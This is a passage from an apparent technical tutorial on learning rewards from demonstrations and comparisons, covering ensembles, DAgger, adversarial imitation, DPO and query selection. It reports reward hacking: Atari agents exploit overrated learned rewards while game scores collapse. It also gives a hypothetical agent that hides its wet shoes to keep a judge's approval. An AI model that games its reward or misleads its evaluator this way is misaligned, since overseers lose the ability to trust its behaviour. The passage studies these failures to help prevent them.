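In the earlier example with 10 common and 100 rare responses, a single reward model almost always ranks a rare response first. With five models whose errors are independent, ranking responses by their average score puts a rare response first more than half the time, while ranking them by their lowest score does so only about 1% of the time.

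That calculation assumes independent errors, which is optimistic for models trained on the same comparisons. If half the variance of each error is common to all five models, the lowest score again favours a rare response about 70% of the time. If the errors are identical, the ensemble has no effect, however many members are trained the same way. For example, if every member scored walks by whether they run beside the river, all of them would give the flooded path 3, and their agreement would look like confidence.

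Averaging five learned rewards removed the failures in McKinney and colleagues' grid world, where different networks evidently made different mistakes about the outside cells. Zeng and colleagues' method for learning from demonstrations uses an ensemble to measure uncertainty about the transition probabilities rather than the reward. This protects the agent from errors in its model of the world, but the reward can still be wrong where the transitions are well known.

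### Counting the comparisons

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, argue that no one has properly explained how disagreement within an ensemble relates to uncertainty about people's preferences. They base uncertainty on the number of comparisons instead. The usual fit assigns an infinite reward to a trajectory that won its only comparison, but a finite reward to one that won 90 out of 100.

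The method models each trajectory's chance of beating an average trajectory with a Beta distribution, which narrows as wins and losses accumulate. In a simple version, each trajectory starts with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss.

| Record | Average estimated chance of winning | Chance exceeded with 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 win in 1 comparison | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 90 wins in 100 comparisons | 0.89 | 0.85 |

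The full method learns these distributions with a neural network, uses them as a prior when fitting the rewards, and trains a model that generates a range of possible rewards for each step. The policy then maximises its average return over the worst outcomes rather than all of them. Xu and colleagues report that the method outperformed others in simple mazes and robot control, especially in the worst cases, and also worked for language models.

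### What caution costs

In an illustration by Xu and colleagues, the policy takes a longer route because judges have compared trajectories on the shorter one less often. If the shorter route really is better, the policy does worse by avoiding it. The same happens in the odd-response example if the learned reward is right and the odd response is worth 1. With the KL weight of 0.1 that made the error nearly harmless, the policy then misses 99% of the possible gain.

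Experiments suggest that how much performance a policy loses by staying near the data varies widely. With virtual preferences, Zhang and colleagues' pushing robot did only about as well as its weakest recordings until the learner allowed for errors in the automatic answers. Tien and colleagues' policy got worse when they added a penalty for leaving the data. In contrast, Song and colleagues' summarising model stayed closer to its reference policy than a model trained with DPO alone, and also wrote better summaries.

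Researchers also disagree about when a policy's move away from its data is a bad sign. DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its data, so other responses must become more likely. Huang and colleagues show that the extra probability can go to an overrated response. Song and colleagues point out that developers can want probability to move to responses outside the data if the data contain only mediocre ones.

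Their example has three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the third, which is the best, is missing from the data. Suppose judges compare only the first two and value the second 1 higher. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the third response must be 2 better than the first. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the policy would still produce the third response only about 4% of the time if the reference policy produced it one time in a million and the second response half the time. The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues, with the first response as the baseline, would choose the third as long as the uncertainty about the difference between the first two was less than 1. But this relies on the reward being a weighted sum of those features. The feeding robot's learned reward similarly extrapolated to positions behind the mouth, where it was wrong.

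## Collecting new data where the policy goes

A learner can let the policy move and collect new data wherever it goes, instead of keeping the policy near the existing data. When learning from demonstrations, the learner asks the expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches, and when learning from comparisons, it shows the judge the policy's current behavior.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

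Ross and colleagues developed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to collect data that demonstrations leave out, such as what to do after a wrong turn. The learner first trains a policy to imitate the expert's demonstrations. It then runs that policy, and the expert says what she would have done in each state it reached. The learner adds her answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats. After a few rounds, the dataset includes the wrong streets the learner turned onto and how the expert would get back from each. Because the first few policies may reach states that a better one never would, the expert can also take over for some steps in early rounds.

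To see why this works, let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the imitation error of a policy $\pi$ in the states that the policy from round $i$ reaches. The learner wants $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ to be small, since that is the policy's error in its own states. Each new policy is the best fit to all the states from earlier rounds. For suitable error measures, results from the theory of online learning then guarantee that

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i) \ \le\ \min_\pi \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N,$$

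where $\gamma_N$ shrinks as the number of rounds $N$ grows. Call the minimum on the right $\epsilon_N$. At least one of the $N$ policies does no worse than their average, so its error in its own states is at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$. By the earlier bound for learners whose mistakes the expert could repair, its extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $T$ is the length of the task and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

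The guarantee is useful only if $\epsilon_N$ and $u$ are both small. If the robot lacks a sensor that the expert relies on, no available policy imitates her well, and $\epsilon_N$ stays large however many rounds of labels she provides. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the trip, as when a car drives off a cliff, $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound grows with $T^2$ again. The expert's advice on what to do after the fall doesn't help, because the car can't recover.

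Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A linear controller learned from a person's demonstrations to steer using a shrunken image of the screen. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 data points. Plain imitation didn't improve with more laps, because the person's laps were similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. The DAgger policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen. An earlier method by two of the same researchers still fell off about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

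The result was similar in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator never learned what to do when standing right against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, so the planner labelled those positions. DAgger's policies eventually travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

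The gain was much smaller in reading handwritten words, where a wrong guess at one letter only slightly affects the next. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

This is consistent with the finding of Foster and colleagues that errors need not compound in plain imitation if the learner can represent the expert's policy, because a linear controller can hardly represent a person playing a racing game. Their results also assume that training finds the best-fitting policy exactly. Zeng and colleagues point out in their 2026 tutorial that this cannot be guaranteed for neural networks, and they know of no study of how the resulting errors affect performance.

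### Refitting the reward against the learner

DAgger needs an expert who keeps answering questions. Maximum-entropy and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning need only the original demonstrations, which they compare with the learner's current behaviour. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe the most widely used methods as a game. One player looks for a reward $f$ under which the expert does much better than the learner. The other trains the learner on that reward. Then the first player looks again. If $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under $f$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, the game is

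$$\min_\pi \max_f \ J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f).$$

Suppose training reaches a policy whose average reward per step is at most $\epsilon$ below the expert's under every allowed reward function. If the target reward is one of those allowed, the learner's total reward over $T$ steps is at most $\epsilon T$ below the expert's. This bound doesn't grow with the square of $T$ because the per-step gap already includes the effects of the learner's mistakes on later steps.

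The drawback is heavy computation, because each round requires solving a complete reinforcement-learning problem. In the worst case, the number of interactions with the environment is on the order of the number of actions raised to the power $T$, which for three actions and twenty steps is about 3.5 billion. Swamy and colleagues greatly reduce this number by starting the learner from states the expert visited, so it doesn't have to find them by trial and error. But a learner that starts only from those states gets little practice recovering from the states it reaches on its own, and in the worst case its loss again grows with $T^2$. They therefore start some episodes from the expert's states and others from the usual starting states. In simulated control tasks, this mixture learned faster than the standard methods.

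A reward that guides training in this way can be useless afterwards. Take the woman in the two rooms, who goes to B 80% of the time. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a classifier $D$ estimates the probability that a given move came from the learner and not from her, and the learner's reward for the move is $-\ln D$. (Zeng and colleagues give a version for language models.) If the classifier sees equally many moves from both, the best $D$ for a move is the learner's frequency divided by the sum of the two frequencies. Without an entropy bonus for the learner, the rewards are:

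| How often the learner goes to B | Reward for going to B | Reward for going to A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 1.61 |

The changing reward steers the learner towards 80% from either side. Once the learner gets there, the reward is the same for both rooms, and a new agent trained on it would have no reason to prefer B. If training stopped while the learner was at 95%, a new agent trained on the last reward would always go to A.

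Other methods in this family produce more informative results. A maximum-entropy method that bases reward on the woman's destination learns a reward 1.39 higher for B, and a new agent with the same entropy bonus would again choose B 80% of the time. The adversarial method that Fu and colleagues used for their transfer experiments also keeps information about her choices in its final functions. The rewards from both methods are still ambiguous, as is any reward learned from demonstrations.

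### Three ways to train on comparisons

For methods that learn from comparisons, "online" can mean two things. Some methods sample new responses from the policy but collect no new judgments, while others also ask the judge to compare the new responses.

| Arrangement | Responses used to train the policy | What scores them | New judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons, as in DPO | Recorded pairs | The recorded choices | None |
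| Fixed reward model, as in the usual two-stage procedure | Fresh ones from the policy | A reward model fitted beforehand | None |
| New comparisons, as in the set-up of Christiano and colleagues | Fresh ones from the policy | A reward model refitted as judgements come in | Throughout |

The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues lists several algorithms for the reinforcement-learning stage of the two-stage procedure, all of which draw responses from the current policy. One of them, RLOO, samples a few responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others. Scores of 7, 6 and 5 become 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and so do scores of 107, 106 and 105. The free constant for each prompt, which comparisons can't determine, therefore has no effect on training.

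New responses alone can't correct a wrong score. In the odd-response example, the learned reward for the odd response is 1 and the target reward is 0. A fixed reward model will give that response a 1 however often the policy produces it. A hundred new comparisons between the odd response and the usual one would estimate the difference in reward at about −0.8, with a standard error of 0.22. Only 0.2% of pairs from the original source contain one of each, so getting a hundred such pairs from that source would take about 50,000 comparisons.

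It also matters what the fresh response is compared with. If the policy already gives the odd response every time and the developers draw both responses in each pair from the policy, the judge compares the odd response with itself. Her answers then provide no information, however many she gives. The developers can avoid this by pairing the policy's responses with some from the reference policy.

### Fixed and fresh labels in simulated robots and Atari games

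Christiano and colleagues compared the two schedules in 2017. Normally, they first asked about clips from an untrained policy and then kept asking questions during training, at a rate that halved each time the length of training doubled. The alternative was to ask all the questions at the beginning. A program answered according to the target reward, giving 700 answers for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

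Training on fixed labels did poorly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy's behaviour changes as it learns, so a reward fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, fixed labels sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, and its rallies repeated the same sequence forever. This is probably because beginners at Pong lose far more points than they win, so the early clips contain many examples of what to avoid and few of what to aim for. Collecting new labels during training would have let people compare clips of an endless rally with clips of a won point.

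In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games with demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons per game. The first 500 comparisons came from the agent's behaviour after it had imitated the demonstrations. They collected the other 6,300 during 50 million steps of training, at a rate that fell to about an eleventh of its initial level by the end. To test a different kind of fixed label, they then took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

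The new agent had the benefit of all 6,800 labels from its first step, but it did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learned reward kept rising during training while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. With continued labelling, such behaviour soon appears in the clips the judge sees, and the judge marks it down. Ibarz and colleagues also saw the score drop while the learned reward rose in some runs with continued labelling, but only temporarily.

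They suggest that timing made some of these rewards exploitable. The learned rewards matched the score well when summed over 1,000 steps but less well when summed over 25, so an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment.

In the experiment by Christiano and colleagues, the labels were collected too early in training to describe good play. In the one by Ibarz and colleagues, they came from a whole course of training, but a different agent's, which was also the problem in the retraining experiments of McKinney and colleagues. The first two studies used programs instead of people to judge behavior in most runs, and six of the nine Atari games showed no dramatic failure, so they don't establish how often fixed labels fail, but they show that when and where labels are collected can matter more than how many there are.

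### Why DPO needs wider coverage

For language models, Song and colleagues compared DPO, which trains on fixed comparisons, with KL-penalised reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model. Neither method collects new judgements. They proved that, to guarantee a good result, DPO needs the reference policy to cover every possible policy, while reinforcement learning needs it to cover only policies within a certain divergence of the reference policy.

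The earlier policy that writes verse 10% of the time, although its reference policy never does, illustrates their counterexample. A small error is enough to produce it. If DPO's implicit reward is too low by the same amount $\delta$ for the polite and the brusque reply, the probability of each is $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times what it should be, which leaves

$$\pi(\text{verse}) = 1 - e^{-\delta/\beta}.$$

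If $\delta$ is 0.1, the policy writes verse about 10% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 63% when $\beta$ is 0.1. In both cases the policy's divergence is infinite, so the penalised objective is minus infinity.

Reinforcement learning rules this policy out because it measures the penalty on the policy's own responses. As soon as the policy writes verse, the penalty exceeds any reward a bounded reward model can give. Song and colleagues note that a reward model with unlimited scores would allow the same failure, but developers usually clip or normalise the scores.

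Like the earlier bound for training with a KL penalty, DPO's guarantee bounds regret by a constant times $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$. But $C$ is now the largest ratio over all policies, not just nearby ones, so it can be much larger.

This is a difference between worst cases, and the infinite loss overstates it because a real language model gives every response some probability. If the reference probability of verse were one in a trillion and the trained policy wrote verse 10% of the time, this would add about 2.5 to the divergence. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty would be 0.25. Whether the policy would be worse for the user depends on how good the verse is, and the comparisons contain no information about that.

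### How sampling can help without new information

Several studies have found that drawing responses from a policy helps, which is surprising because doing so gives no new information about what the judge prefers. Song and colleagues summarise three of these studies from 2024. Tang and colleagues repeatedly got better results from online methods than from offline ones, and after checking a range of explanations they concluded that sampling from the current policy was essential. Tajwar and colleagues found that combining sampling with DPO-style training worked best. Xu and colleagues also found an online method better, with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, outperforming DPO. They attributed this to DPO allowing undesirable policies that PPO rules out.

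The hybrid method of Song and colleagues isolates part of the effect, because it differs from DPO only in the KL penalty on fresh responses. The table gives results for a 2.8-billion-parameter summarization model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. MT-Bench tests models on two-turn conversations.

| | Before this training | DPO | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate, judged by GPT-4 | – | 44.4% | 50.5% |
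| Summaries: divergence from the reference policy | 0 | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat: AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 26.0 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Chat: MT-Bench | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

Since no judge provided new feedback, the improvement over DPO must come from applying the penalty to responses the policy itself generates. The hybrid also drifted less when both methods were trained on the same comparisons five times. But on MT-Bench it only avoided the drop in score that DPO caused, and on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning the two averages differed by just 0.2 points. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO still achieves higher win rates on the summaries. The penalty is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

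A separate reward model may also generalise better than an implicit reward. DPO has to represent what makes a summary good through the probabilities of complete texts, whereas a reward model only has to recognise a good summary. Recognising one can be easier than producing one, which was the reason for using comparisons instead of demonstrations. If a few thousand comparisons are enough to train a reward model to recognise good summaries, the policy can then train on an unlimited number of its own. This advantage lasts only as long as the reward model scores the policy's outputs accurately, so it is compatible with the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

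### Choosing informative questions

A judge can answer only a tiny fraction of the questions that a learner could ask, so it makes sense to choose them well. A common method trains several reward models and asks about the pairs on which they disagree. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measure disagreement by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that predict a win for the first clip. The alternative they consider is the expected information gain,

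$$H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K H(q_k),$$

where $q_k$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to a win for the first clip, $\bar q$ is the average of these probabilities, and $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with that probability.

The two measures can differ a great deal. Suppose two models predict 0.51 and 0.49 respectively for one pair of clips, and 0.9 and 0.1 for another. Their votes differ on both pairs, so the disagreement is 0.25 each time. But the expected information gain is about 0.0003 bits for the first pair and about 0.53 bits for the second. On the first pair, both models predict something close to a coin toss, so the answer will hardly show which of them is right.

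Even so, Shin and colleagues, who chose their questions from a fixed set of recordings, found that disagreement within an ensemble worked best. In one example, a simulated robot had only moved between random pairs of points, and a person who wanted it to circle anticlockwise compared short stretches of these movements. The trained robot circled continuously. This worked because the recordings together contained every piece of a circle, although none contained a full one. New answers about old recordings can teach a new task, but only if the recordings cover everywhere the policy needs to go.

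Shin and colleagues also tried replacing all the rewards in many standard test problems with zero or another constant. The resulting policies were often as good as those trained with the original rewards, or better. Success in such a problem is little evidence that a learned reward is good, so they restricted their comparisons to problems where the reward matters.

Choosing pairs by disagreement has worked less well with fresh behaviour. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed the judge those on which three reward models disagreed most. In some tasks, this made performance worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that the method was no better than random choice and slowed training, so they dropped it. This may be because random clips of the current policy already come from the situations that matter, whereas a fixed collection contains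 many irrelevant or obvious pairs.

Choosing pairs at random also has an advantage when all the models make the same mistake. If they all overrate the flooded path, choosing questions by model disagreement will never lead to one about it. If a policy takes the path every day and one walk in five is wet, ten random pairs of its walks have a 98% chance of including at least one pair with a dry walk and a wet one.

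Questions chosen by a perfect measure of information might still be the wrong ones, because information about the reward isn't always useful for choosing a policy. Learning whether a flooded walk is worth −1 or −100 would be highly informative, but the commuter should take the road in either case. If the flooded walk is worth −1, it matters much more whether the dry walk is worth 12 or 13, because the path averages 9.4 or 10.2 and the road is worth 10. Christiano and colleagues recognised that questions should ideally be chosen by the expected value of the answer, but left this to later work.

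### Costs, blind spots and ambiguity that remains

New labels take time and money. The contractors employed by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare two short clips, so 5,000 labels took about five hours. At the US minimum wage, that was about $36, compared with about $25 for computing. Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 labels an hour. At that rate, the 810,000 comparisons needed to measure a difference of 9 in return to within 0.1 would take 1,080 hours. Judging two long answers to a difficult question takes far longer than judging two clips.

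People also label slowly compared with how fast the policy acts. Ibarz and colleagues received human labels about every six hours, and the agent took around 1.2 million steps in that time. An agent can find and exploit an error in the learned reward before the next batch of labels arrives. Christiano and colleagues suspected that their contractors' uneven working hours concentrated the labels on narrow parts of the game.

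New labels also don't help if the judge is wrong about the new behaviour. The human judges in the Atari experiments mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which did little harm in most games. Their deliberate choices did more harm, even though all the labels were fresh. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, and this trapped it in repetitive behaviour. The judge who sees only dry shoes on arrival has the same problem. If the agent changes its shoes before arriving, each new walk will confirm her high opinion of the river path.

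Developers can save money by having a language model do the labelling, but if that model stays fixed, collecting new comparisons from it amounts to using a fixed reward model. Its judgements of new responses depend on how it generalises from its own training data. In the story-writing experiment of Raychev and colleagues, each small judge kept comparing the policy's new stories, and some policies still got much worse by the target judge's standards.

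New data can remove some kinds of ambiguity but not others. For example, if all the earlier comparisons came from a dry summer, a policy that takes the path in wet weather supplies the missing examples of flooded walks. Comparing a new pair of responses can also link two groups that no earlier comparison linked.

But if the judge compares only whole walks, no number of walks by a new policy will show how a walk's return divides among its steps. Learning that requires asking the judge about shorter clips. DAgger has a similar limit. If the robot stands on the flooded path and asks the commuter what to do, and she tells it to walk on, it learns the right action but not how much she minds getting wet.
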